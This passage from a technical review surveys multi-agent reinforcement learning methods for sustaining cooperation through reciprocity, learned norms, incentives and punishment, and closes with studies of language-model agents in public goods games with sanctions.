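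The same penalty discourages the imitator from defecting first. An unprovoked theft opens a gap of 0.35, and if the innovator does not respond, the penalties add up to about 1.26 before scaling.

Eccles and colleagues divide the penalty by its average size in each batch of experience and multiply it by a weight c, which keeps its average contribution constant. If defections cause all the gaps and become ten times rarer, each remaining one counts about ten times as much, which offsets the fall in visitation frequency. But when a batch contains no defections, the scaling magnifies small errors in the niceness estimates instead.

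### Results in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Eccles and colleagues paired one innovator with one imitator in Coins, where two players who collect only their own coins can earn about 50 points together in a 500-step episode. These pairs earned more than two selfish agents, and their innovators took fewer of the other player's coins. They did not do as well as approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues attribute the gap to that method's clearer response to defection, since it switches completely from a cooperative policy to a selfish one.

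In Cleanup and Harvest, one innovator trained with four imitators. In Cleanup, these groups cleaned far more and had a much higher collective return than groups of five selfish agents. In a typical episode, the innovator periodically went to clean the water and several imitators joined in. The imitators could punish a lazy innovator by cleaning less, which avoids the 51-point loss from each fine.

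For Harvest, Eccles and colleagues measured how far into the episode the average apple was eaten. Steady harvesting would give 0.5, but selfish agents scored 0.1 because they stripped the patches early. Groups with imitators also over-harvested for a time during training, then recovered and harvested more sustainably. They recovered faster with the hand-written measure than with the learned one because the imitators did not first have to discover which actions were harmful.

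To check whether the imitators in Cleanup were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict every agent's actions. They used the strength of its internal connections to estimate how much one agent influenced another. With the hand-written measure of niceness, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the other direction. With the learned measure, the figures were 0.35 and 0.21. Influence between selfish agents was 0.27, so the innovator influenced imitators only slightly more with the learned measure than selfish agents influenced each other.

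Eccles and colleagues then took an innovator that had learned to cooperate in Cleanup and trained several copies of it together, without imitators. Cleaning and collective reward fell quickly as the copies returned to free-riding. Cooperation therefore depended on the imitators' continued presence. But taking the imitators away removed both their cleaning and their retaliation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the threat of retaliation contributed. Forcing the innovator to defect in a group with frozen policies would have tested this more directly.

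### Actions the innovator rarely takes

The problem of unvisited states also affects the reward itself, because the niceness network is trained only on the innovator's actions, but the imitator also uses it to judge its own. Once the innovator stops taking the imitator's coins, the network's estimate for a retaliatory theft may be wrong, and so may the reward for retaliating.

Eccles and colleagues' remedy is to discourage the imitator from taking actions the innovator rarely takes. They add a training penalty for differences between the two agents' policies:

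$$L=c_{KL}\sum_a \pi_{im}(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{im}(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_{inv}(a\mid s)}$$

Here π_im is the imitator's policy, π̂_inv is its estimate of the innovator's policy, and c_KL is a weight, set to 0.03 in Coins and 0.1 in the other games.

In Cleanup, this term alone did no better than selfish training, because copying the innovator's general habits gives the innovator no feedback on what it has just done. The niceness penalty alone sometimes produced cooperation, but the results varied more between runs. Eccles and colleagues suggest that the penalty often works despite the missing data because some actions harm others in any circumstances.

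The remedy can also weaken punishment. Suppose an imitator retaliates half the time in a state with two possible actions. The sum in the formula is 0.51 if the innovator takes the harmful action 10% of the time in that state, and 2.76 if it does so only 0.1% of the time. The more reliably the innovator cooperates, the more strongly this term discourages the imitator from staying ready to retaliate.

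### Reciprocators and the running balance

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, introduced agents called Reciprocators, which keep an account of harm and help in both directions. An action's *influence* is the difference between the other agent's expected reward after that action and its average expected reward under the acting agent's policy. After each step, the Reciprocator updates its balance with the partner:

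$$B_t=B_{t-1}+I_t^{\text{received}}-I_t^{\text{given}}$$

Its bonus is the previous balance times the influence of its current action on the partner:

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}}=B_{t-1}\,I_t^{\text{given}}$$

Suppose the partner has lowered the Reciprocator's expected reward by 2 points, so the balance is −2. If the Reciprocator then lowers the partner's expected reward by 2 points, it earns a bonus of (−2)(−2) = 4 and the balance returns to zero. If it instead raises the partner's expected reward by 2 points, the bonus is −4. When the balance is positive, helping the partner earns a positive bonus.

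This formula does not reduce the weight of old wrongs over time or penalise excessive responses. An agent that retaliates for 2 points of harm by doing 50 would earn a bonus of 100. The squared gap used for imitators would strongly discourage such a response.

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2, comparing them with naive learners and with methods that try to influence a partner's learning. One of these methods, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), learns from thousands of complete training runs before it plays its partner.

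| Partner | Reciprocator's average reward | Naive learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.98 |
| Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness | −1.05 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −1.06 | −1.88 |

M-FOS gained only a small advantage against the Reciprocator, earning −0.98, compared with −0.65 against the naive learner. In a version of Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps on average. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 points reported for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness when it had to estimate the partner's policy. A Reciprocator also led a naive learner to collect more of its own coins, whereas M-FOS mostly took coins before the naive learner could reach them.

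### When predictable behaviour stops counting

Influence compares an action with the partner's usual behaviour, so an expected action has little influence. If a defection does h points more harm than cooperation and the partner defects with probability p, the measured influence of a defection is −(1−p)h. Each defection therefore counts as 0.95h of harm from a partner that defects 5% of the time, but only 0.05h from one that defects 95% of the time. Learned niceness has the same property.

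This helps preserve a response to betrayal after long cooperation, because the defection is a surprise and counts almost in full. But the agent eventually earns little bonus for retaliating against a steady defector. To slow this adjustment, Zhou and colleagues estimate the partner's usual behaviour from several batches of past play. In Coins they stored only four batches, so if a partner kept to a new policy, that policy would soon count as its usual behaviour.

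Predictable cooperation also stops counting toward the bonus. In one run against a naive learner, the Reciprocator first learned to play like tit-for-tat, and the naive learner began to cooperate reliably. That cooperation then had almost no measured influence, so the bonus faded and the environment reward led the Reciprocator to exploit the naive learner. The naive learner began to defect more and became less predictable, and the bonus brought the Reciprocator back to cooperation. The two agents' cooperation kept rising and falling in this cycle.

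Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the method independently in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and found it easier to exploit. They used the released code because it passed their check for influencing a partner's learning in all eight runs, whereas the formula in the 2024 paper passed in none.

The tournament used prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, with learning between matches. The Reciprocator averaged 1.08 points per round against a naive learner, which averaged 1.93, and 1.55 against M-FOS, which averaged 2.61. The Reciprocator still had some protection against M-FOS compared with the naive learner, which earned 1.08 while M-FOS earned 3.88. Overall, the Reciprocator came seventh of nine.

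The Reciprocator did better with copies of itself, ranking second of five methods across four games. But it needed a lot of information. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues gave it the partner's policy and payoffs, and 2,048 unscored practice matches before every update. They ran Coins for only 16 episodes per pairing, too few for the Reciprocator's influence to appear, so its last place there is weak evidence against it.

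### Frozen agents as teachers

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation leaves the reward unchanged and alters the value that an agent uses to choose actions. Morri and colleagues define a cooperative value and a punishing value:

$$Q^C=Q(s,a_i,a_j)+\alpha_C\,Q(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$
$$Q^D=Q(s,a_i,a_j)-\alpha_D\,Q(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

The first term is the agent's own expected reward and the second is its estimate of the partner's, where â_j is the partner's predicted reply. The weights α_C and α_D determine how strongly the agent favours helping or hurting the partner.

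The agent switches to punishment when the running total of its partner's shortfalls reaches a threshold. A shortfall is how much worse the partner's action was for the agent than the action the agent's own cooperative policy would have chosen on average. The total can't fall below zero. In a game with two actions, it tends to grow if the partner defects more often than the agent's cooperative policy would, so the agent tolerates roughly as many defections as it would make itself.

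Morri and colleagues first paired each algorithm with a copy of itself in three repeated games. One was the traveller's dilemma, where two players each choose a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. The players earn the most in total when both choose 10, but either could then earn more by choosing 9.

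The new agents reached the highest possible total in all three games and stayed there, using only the cooperative value. Six standard algorithms did worse, including one that trained on both players' combined reward. The result also held when the two players' payoffs differed in size.

In the traveller's dilemma, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner exploited an agent that used only the cooperative value. The agent earned 4.9 and its partner 8.5. The table shows each pair's total reward when the agent could switch to punishment. A frozen teacher uses policies trained in advance, while one that is still learning develops them as it plays the selfish learner.

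| Game | Highest possible total | Two selfish learners | With a frozen teacher | With a teacher still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone loses a point. The frozen teacher's advantage in the traveller's dilemma is uncertain, because results varied by 1.7 to 2.9 points between runs.

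Freezing the teacher preserves its punishment, even if it works badly. If the teacher keeps learning, it could lose the punishment once its partner stops defecting, but Morri and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

### Chains of retaliation

When two agents answer in kind, one mistake can start a series of retaliations, as it does between tit-for-tat players. Keeping a running balance should prevent this, because an equal repayment returns the balance to zero, but both agents have to measure harm the same way.

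Suppose each agent overestimates the harm it receives by 20%, keeps an otherwise accurate account, and always repays in full. One agent does 1 point of harm by mistake, and the other repays 1.2 points. The first counts this as 1.44 points, so it does another 0.44 points of harm to even the score. The next two repayments are 0.53 and 0.63 points, and each later one is 20% larger than the last. Letting the agents' memory of past harm fade can stop the feud, but it sometimes lets deliberate defections go unpunished.

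Eccles and colleagues avoided this risk by giving each group only one innovator. The imitators matched the innovator, not each other, and the innovator had no bonus for retaliating, so their results do not show what would happen in a group where every agent reciprocates.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* offers some related evidence, though its agents do not use a reciprocity bonus. Mahadew and Shock (2026) ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes reversed an agent's intended move. Their agents knew how often this happened and estimated whether a defection was deliberate. With 5% noise, two such agents cooperated more than agents that took every defection at face value. Between 10% and 15% noise, their rate of mutual cooperation collapsed to 0.25. This collapse did not occur when one of these agents played against a fixed tit-for-tat strategy.

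The agents could still recognise accidents. According to Mahadew and Shock, a few accidental defections led to deliberate retaliation, which each agent correctly recognised as hostile. The estimated chance that a partner would keep intending to cooperate for five rounds fell from 61% at 10% noise to 26% at 15%. Better recognition of intent may therefore not stop a feud once both sides are retaliating.

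Reciprocity can also make agents more aggressive without causing endless retaliation. In the two-player version of Cleanup, pairs of Morri and colleagues' cooperative agents attempted about 11,000 zaps during training. The agent that could switch to punishment attempted about 60,000 when paired with a selfish learner.

### Symmetry, observation and weights

All three methods need to observe how other agents act, but they differ in what else they require.

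| Method | Needs the other agent's rewards | Needs similar roles |
|---|---|---|
| Imitators with learned niceness | No | Yes, including the same payoffs |
| Reciprocators | Yes | No |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | No | Same actions and rules, but payoffs can differ in size |

Learned niceness would not work between a buyer and a seller, for example, because the imitator has to judge its own actions as if the innovator had taken them. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view so that the game looked the same to both players. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation has so far worked only with two players, where it is clear who defected and whom to punish.

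The weights also need tuning by hand. Eccles and colleagues set the weight on the niceness penalty separately for each game, from 0.02 to 3.0. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the Reciprocators' bonus by 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and by 1 in Coins. They acknowledge that a poorly chosen weight can sacrifice either the agent's own reward or its long-term influence on the partner.

A bonus weight that works may stop working if the payoffs change. The Reciprocators' bonus multiplies two influences, so making all payoffs ten times larger makes the bonus a hundred times larger. The bonus is then ten times larger relative to the environment reward, although the dilemma is the same.

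Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, showed this kind of sensitivity in a different method, in which agents learn to give each other incentives. The method produced high cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma but failed when they rescaled the payoffs. They propose that agents instead exchange incentives based on differences between their rewards, so that the incentives scale with the payoffs.

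Another way to avoid a hand-set bonus is to calculate how an agent's actions will affect its reputation and therefore its future reward. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) does this with learned models of the other agents, and its learner reached 99% of the reward from full cooperation. However, the learner joined a population that already followed fixed reputation rules, so it did not have to sustain them.

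## Rewards for enforcing group norms, and sanctions that are learned

Reciprocity works best when an agent can tell who has harmed it. In a large group, a free-rider harms everyone a little, and any nearby agent may have to punish it. A designer can reward agents for punishing behaviour the group disapproves of, or let them learn which rewards and penalties change other agents' behaviour.

### Learning what the group punishes

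In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained agents to infer a group's norms from its punishments. The agents can zap each other with a short-range beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps removes the target from the game for 25 steps and takes away 10 points. The agent that fires loses only time.

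Whenever an agent has a chance to zap another, the training system records the image the agent saw just before its decision and labels it 1 if the agent zapped or 0 if it didn't. All agents receive all these records, and each trains its own neural network classifier on them to predict from an image whether the group would punish.

Each update draws 32 records of zaps and 1,024 of restraint, and weights the two sets equally. The classifier therefore learns to flag situations in which agents zap more often than average, even if zaps are rare in those situations. If agents zap on 1% of all chances but on 2% of chances to hit a grey agent, the classifier flags grey agents.

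The agent then gets a bonus on top of its environment reward:

$$\text{bonus}=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if it zaps a flagged agent}\\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps an agent that is not flagged}\\ 0 & \text{if it holds back}\end{cases}$$

In most experiments, β was twice α. The policy also receives the classifier's verdict as an input. Because the agent earns α whether or not the target reforms, enforcement can be worthwhile without meeting the reform condition.

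Early in training, agents act almost at random, but a slight chance tendency to zap grey agents is enough to start a feedback loop. The classifiers flag grey agents, and the bonus encourages everyone to zap them. The extra zaps add to the training records, and agents learn to avoid turning grey.

### Useful, inferior and empty norms

One of the test games was Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 agents eat and replant red, green and blue berries. Berries of each colour grow faster when there are more of that colour, so the group gains by agreeing on one. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and the other half get 2 for a green one. All other berries are worth 1 point. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, which helps others recognise free-riders.

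Over 20 runs, the bonus raised the average share of the leading colour above half. It also increased total reward, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. The agents zapped about as often as agents without the bonus, so the improvement came from using the beam differently. In a version of Cleanup where agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove, the bonus increased both total reward and the number of zaps.

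The feedback loop does not select the best norm. Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents ate every berry that grew, an all-blue field would yield 2.25 times as many points as an even mix of colours, and an all-red or all-green field about 3.4 times as many. A blue norm is much better than no norm, but worth about a third less than a red or green one.

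Agents can also comply in ways that help nobody. In an early version of the game, they kept recolouring berries so that others would not mistake them for free-riders, until Vinitsky and colleagues changed the rule for turning grey. When Tang and colleagues tried the classifier method in Coins, both agents learned to punish every action to get the bonus for punishing, and never learned to collect coins.

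### Why the classifier has to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers partway through each run. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the Cleanup game, collective return rose sharply and then fell.

They suggest two possible causes. Once agents give up a behaviour, the classifier gets no new records of it and may forget that the group disapproved. Alternatively, agents may keep zapping cooperators by accident after free-riding declines, so the classifier learns to flag cooperation. The equal weighting of zaps and restraint could make the second problem worse, because even rare zaps can make a situation stand out from the average.

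Freezing the classifier keeps its criteria for what deserves punishment constant, but the policy that controls whether an agent fires keeps changing. Most groups in Allelopathic Harvest changed little after the first 100 million steps, though one fell back into free-riding.

In the Cleanup game, groups did better when they shared all records than when each classifier learned only from the zaps its own agent saw. Even without shared records, these groups did better than ordinary learners.

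### Arbitrary rules as practice

Agents may become better at punishing if they have more rules to enforce. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a foraging game with 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. The poison harmed only the agent that ate it. Berries were plentiful, so the game was not a social dilemma.

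When an agent ate a taboo berry, the other agents saw it change colour. Zapping took 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fired, but that agent received 35 points if the target was marked by the colour change, for a net gain of 15. Zapping therefore raised an agent's score on average if more than 57% of its targets were marked.

Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, and their total reward was eventually higher than without the taboo, despite the punishments. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised total reward further in the middle of training. With two taboos, agents broke rules more often at first, so they got more practice at punishing, and others learned to avoid the poisonous berry sooner.

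Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually, with learning turned off, by putting each one in an empty room with a marked player for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with two taboos fired sooner than agents trained with one. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more readily early in training later approached the poisonous berry less, with a correlation of −0.86. With two taboos, the correlation was −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

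A 2020 report on the same game, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, describes another benefit. No population with two taboos relapsed into frequently zapping unmarked agents, though some with one taboo did.

However, the extra practice came mostly early in training. Later, agents with two taboos broke fewer rules in total than agents with one, and the advantage in total reward disappeared. So an arbitrary rule keeps sanctioning in use only while agents keep breaking it. Each correct punishment also lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, as much as five healthy berries add.

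In all of these experiments, the environment identified offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The results show that practice helps agents learn to enforce a norm, but not that they would find their own reason to do so.

Newer studies separate complying from enforcing. *NormGym* (2026) places a language model or a person in a group of six to ten agents, and the newcomer must infer a hidden norm from public sanctions. The newcomer can only move or wait, so the study tests only compliance. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents can report each other. Under the simplest rule, a reported agent is removed and earns nothing more. Since the agents compete for a limited total reward, an agent can gain reward by reporting a rival, even one that has broken no norm.

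### Learning which incentives work

With classifier norms and taboos, the designer sets the reward for punishing. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents instead learn how much to reward each other. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum. Because these rewards can't be negative, an agent can sanction others only by withholding reward.

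The agents first play an episode, and each adds the incentives it receives to its environment reward. They update their policies and play again. Each giver then adjusts its incentive function according to the environment reward it earned in the second episode, using the gradient

$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat\theta_j\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta_j}J_i$$

Here η_i is the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θ̂_j is agent j's policy parameters after its update, and J_i is agent i's expected environment reward. The first factor measures how a different incentive would have changed what the recipient learned. The second measures how that change affects the giver's expected environment reward. A separate term penalizes the giver for the incentives it gives.

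In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1, mutual defection −2, exploiting a cooperator 0 and being exploited −3, cooperating always loses an agent 1 point. Suppose its partner pays it η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting. Its probability of cooperating then changes in proportion to

$$\eta_C-\eta_D-1$$

The partner gains 2 points whenever the agent cooperates instead of defecting, so it learns to raise η_C and lower η_D. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents reach mutual cooperation, although the proof leaves out the charge for payments.

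Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards that come later in the same episode. But an incentive affects the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient updates its policy, usually over several episodes. Differentiating through the recipient's policy update credits the giver for this delayed effect.

In the two-player version of a game called Escape Room, one agent has to give up a point to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Agents with incentive functions came close to the best possible total of 9. Ordinary policy-gradient agents that could choose a "give reward" action solved the game in only some of their 20 runs.

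Yang and colleagues also tested pairs of agents on small Cleanup maps without a fining beam. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other ate most of the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pairs collected more apples than inequity-averse agents and nearly as many as agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward.

The method requires the giver to know the recipient's policy parameters and how they change with reward. In a decentralised version, the giver estimates the policy from the recipient's actions, but still needs the recipient's observations and rewards. This version also solved Escape Room, though more slowly.

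The method also does not ensure that both sides cooperate. When one of these agents played the prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself.

### Scaling punishment to harm

Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, Tang and colleagues' method, also adjusts each punishment to the harm done. A pretrained network recognises defection by giving each of another agent's possible actions a probability σ(a), higher for more harmful actions. A training term keeps the network from putting all the probability on one action. An action counts as a defection if its σ(a) is above 1 divided by the number of possible actions.

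When the agent punishes, the strength of the punishment is

$$w=\frac{\sigma(a)}{\max_{a'}\sigma(a')}$$

A punishment of strength w takes wc points from the punisher and wδ from the target, where the designer sets c and δ. In a modified stag hunt, hunting a hare instead of the shared stag was punished with strength 0.36. The strength rose to 0.54 when hunting a hare also reduced payoffs by an extra 0.2 points, and to 1 when the extra reduction was 0.3 points.

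This scale is relative, so the most harmful action always gets a strength of 1, even if it does little damage. If an agent has two possible actions and one is only slightly worse for the punisher, choosing the worse one can bring the full fine.

The agent punishes with a probability equal to the share of past time windows, excluding the first, in which punishment seemed to work. The second window always counts as a success. If windows are numbered from 0, the probability against a partner that always defects is therefore 1/(m−1) in a later window m. Over 100 windows, the agent would punish about 7% as many defections as an agent with a fixed probability of 1. The drawback is that the probability recovers slowly. It is 10% by window 11, and if the partner then responds well for ten windows, it rises only to 55%.

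Tang and colleagues first tested the method in a public goods game with five players. Each contribution of 1 point triples and is split equally among the players, so a contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. If the other four all fine a free-rider, contributing is the better choice when each fine exceeds 0.1. In practice, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost they tested, up to 1.4. Fines of 0.2 did so only when punishers paid 0.4 or less.

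They then compared it with seven other methods in four sequential social dilemmas, with five runs each. In Coins and a snow-clearing game, it reached cooperation faster than its closest rival, D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards. It also did best in a stag hunt and a berry-collecting game, where D3C did worse than ordinary learners. A method that gave agents a bonus for successful punishment did worse than ordinary learners in three of the games because the agents pursued the bonus and neglected the task.

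These comparisons somewhat favour the adaptive method. The scores include environment rewards but not fines or the cost of punishing, so they do not measure the method's full effect on collective return. The fines in each game were also large enough to cancel the gain from defection, and a designer may not know in advance how large a fine that requires.

### When defection becomes rare

The methods store the knowledge needed for punishment in different places, so they lose different parts of it when agents stop defecting.

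| Method | What remains available | What can fade |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier norms | A frozen classifier's judgement and the bonus for acting on it | The policy's tendency to punish flagged agents |
| Arbitrary rules | The payment for punishing marked agents | Skill at punishing, once agents obey all the rules |
| Learned incentives | Payments for cooperation | The ability to distinguish cooperation from defection |
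| Adaptive punishment | The frozen defection network and the rule for punishing | Other agents' experience of being punished |

Yang and colleagues observed this kind of forgetting directly. They tested the reward-giving agent with scripted partners at several points during training in Cleanup. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000, it also rewarded misses, probably because the partner it trained with had stopped missing.

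In Escape Room, the incentives stayed accurate with an exploration floor of 0.1 for two players and 0.3 for three. With three actions and a floor of 0.3, an agent departs from its preferred action on 20% of steps. The floor in Cleanup was 0.05. More exploration may therefore keep the incentives accurate, but we can't tell how much is needed because the games differ in too many other ways.

The rewards agents give each other can also shrink while cooperation continues. In a version of Escape Room where only one agent could reward the other, its partner lost 1 point by moving to the lever. Once the partner had learned to cooperate and was exploring less, it kept pulling the lever even when the reward no longer made up for that loss.

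Adaptive punishment depends least on continued defection. Windows with almost no defection count as successes, so the probability of punishing rises while the threat goes unused. If a partner drifts back to defecting, the rule can punish it immediately, without any relearning. However, the frozen network may not recognise a kind of defection that did not occur during its training.

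## Punishment that hits the wrong target or costs too much

Keeping a punishment in use benefits a group only if the extra cooperation adds more reward than the punishing removes, so cooperation rates alone aren't enough to tell whether the group benefits.

### Measuring the price

In a common version of the public goods game, each of four players gets 20 tokens per round. Every token in the shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing a token adds 0.6 to the group's total but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. Players can then assign each other punishment points, each of which costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

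If punishment raises the group's contributions by ΔC tokens and the players assign P points, the collective return changes by

$$0.6\,\Delta C-4P$$

Each point must therefore raise contributions by about 6.7 tokens to pay for itself. The table gives invented numbers for three groups.

| Tokens per round | No punishment | Frequent punishment | Rare punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, out of 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
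| Group total before punishment | 104 | 116 | 116 |
| Punishment points assigned | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Lost by punishers and targets | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Collective return | 104 | 96 | 112 |

Frequent punishment raises contributions by half but leaves the group 8 tokens worse off than no punishment. If the players later need only one punishment point per round to keep contributions at 60, they gain 8 tokens per round and can recover the earlier losses. A fair measurement therefore covers the whole period, including the rounds when agents learn to cooperate.

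The number of punishments per defection shows how heavily a group punishes, but it can mislead if some punishments fall on cooperators. Let a be the chance that an agent punishes a defector it meets, b the chance that it punishes a cooperator, and x the share of the agents it meets that have just defected. The share of misdirected punishment is

$$\frac{(1-x)\,b}{x\,a+(1-x)\,b}$$

If agents punish defectors with probability a = 0.9 and cooperators with probability b = 0.02, cooperators receive 8% of punishments when a fifth of agents defect and 69% when only 1% do. Punishments per defection rise from about 1 to 2.9. Both figures look worse only because defection has become rarer, since a and b have not changed. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for worse targeting by reporting a and b separately.

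The two rates also determine how well punishment deters. If an agent gains G by defecting and loses f when punished, punishment deters defection only if (a − b)f is greater than G. Misdirected punishment therefore weakens the incentive to cooperate, in addition to destroying reward. If agents punish cooperators as often as defectors, a − b is zero and no punishment is large enough to deter defection.

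Counter-punishment multiplies the losses from punishment. If each punishment provokes another with probability r, one punishment leads to 1/(1−r) punishments on average, including itself. This doubles the losses at r = 0.5 and multiplies them by five at r = 0.8. Researchers can estimate r by comparing how often agents punish someone who has just punished them with how often they punish the same agent at other times.

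### Antisocial punishment in human groups

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 7,100 people under 360 versions of a public goods game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Punishment was more effective in longer games, and how much more depended on whether the players could communicate.

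Some groups also punish the people who contribute most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, compared 16 participant groups from around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. This antisocial punishment sometimes cancelled the effect of punishment on cooperation, as the deterrence condition predicts when a and b are close. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* cites students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens who often punished people more generous than themselves.

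### Language models that punish contributors

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same four-player game for ten rounds with Qwen 2.5 language models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without special training for the game. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, a punishment stage raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Models of all six sizes contributed less with the punishment stage than without it, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

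Agents that contributed more also received more punishment at three model sizes. Each extra token contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment at 1.5B, 0.54 at 7B and 0.41 at 14B. If these figures are in punishment points, a 1.5B agent lost about 1.9 tokens to punishment for each extra token it contributed, on top of the usual 0.6-token loss from contributing. At 0.5B and 3B, contribution and punishment were almost unrelated.

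At 32B the pattern reversed, and each extra token contributed was associated with 0.25 less punishment. On the same reading, contributing a token saved an agent 0.75 tokens in punishment, slightly more than the 0.6 it gave up. Contributions still did not rise, so poor targeting cannot explain the whole result. Teo's published example of a mid-game prompt lists past contributions and earnings but does not mention punishment, so the agents may have had little chance to connect punishment with their contributions.

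Teo found no sign of retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it assigned in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. However, the agents did not know who had punished them, so they could not have singled out their punishers. At 1.5B and 14B, the bias against high contributors already appeared in round one, before any agent had a reason to retaliate.

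The targeting results are tentative because they changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. Teo's software also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

### Near-full contributions in Avalon-M1

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report a much better result with a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained it by reinforcement learning to work in teams of up to nine copies, which all received the same reward. They then tested versions saved during training in several social dilemmas.

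In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed an average of 81% of their tokens at training step 100, the peak, then 31% at step 150 and about half at step 200. From step 150 on, no agent contributed in the final round in 71% of runs. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, so further training made cooperation less reliable only in the game without punishment.

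Neither study trained its models on the public goods game. Avalon-M1's training covered 147 other environments, including software projects, financial tasks and games. Its agents' contributions were already high at step 50 and showed no trend afterwards, so there is little reason to credit the shared reward for them. The models also differ in size and earlier training. Avalon-M1 agents reason in writing before they act, whereas Teo's prompts asked only for numbers. Any of these differences could explain why the punishment stage worked in one study and failed in the other.

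Zarov and colleagues also don't show how much agents lose to punishment, because they report contributions but not the number of punishments or the agents' earnings after them. Contributions of 95% could come from a threat that agents rarely carry out or from constant fining. A forced-deviation test, with one agent made to contribute nothing, would show whether the others punish it.

### Reasoning models that avoid sanctions

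Agents may also avoid punishment by leaving the group that can impose it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven language-model agents chose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Both groups played a public goods game, but only members of one, the sanctioning group, could punish or reward each other. A punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, and a reward moved 1 token from the giver to the recipient.

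OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini joined the sanctioning group only 28% of the time. It contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. In one written explanation, it chose to contribute nothing because the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B, a model without this kind of reasoning training, joined the sanctioning group almost every time and contributed 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 people contributed in an earlier experiment with the same choice.

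We can also use the published averages to estimate how much punishment reduced earnings. Without punishment, an agent would earn 40 tokens per round plus 0.6 for each token the average agent contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so any shortfall must come from punishment.

| Model | Average contribution | Expected earnings without punishment | Actual earnings | Lost to punishment |
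|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini-high (one run) | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

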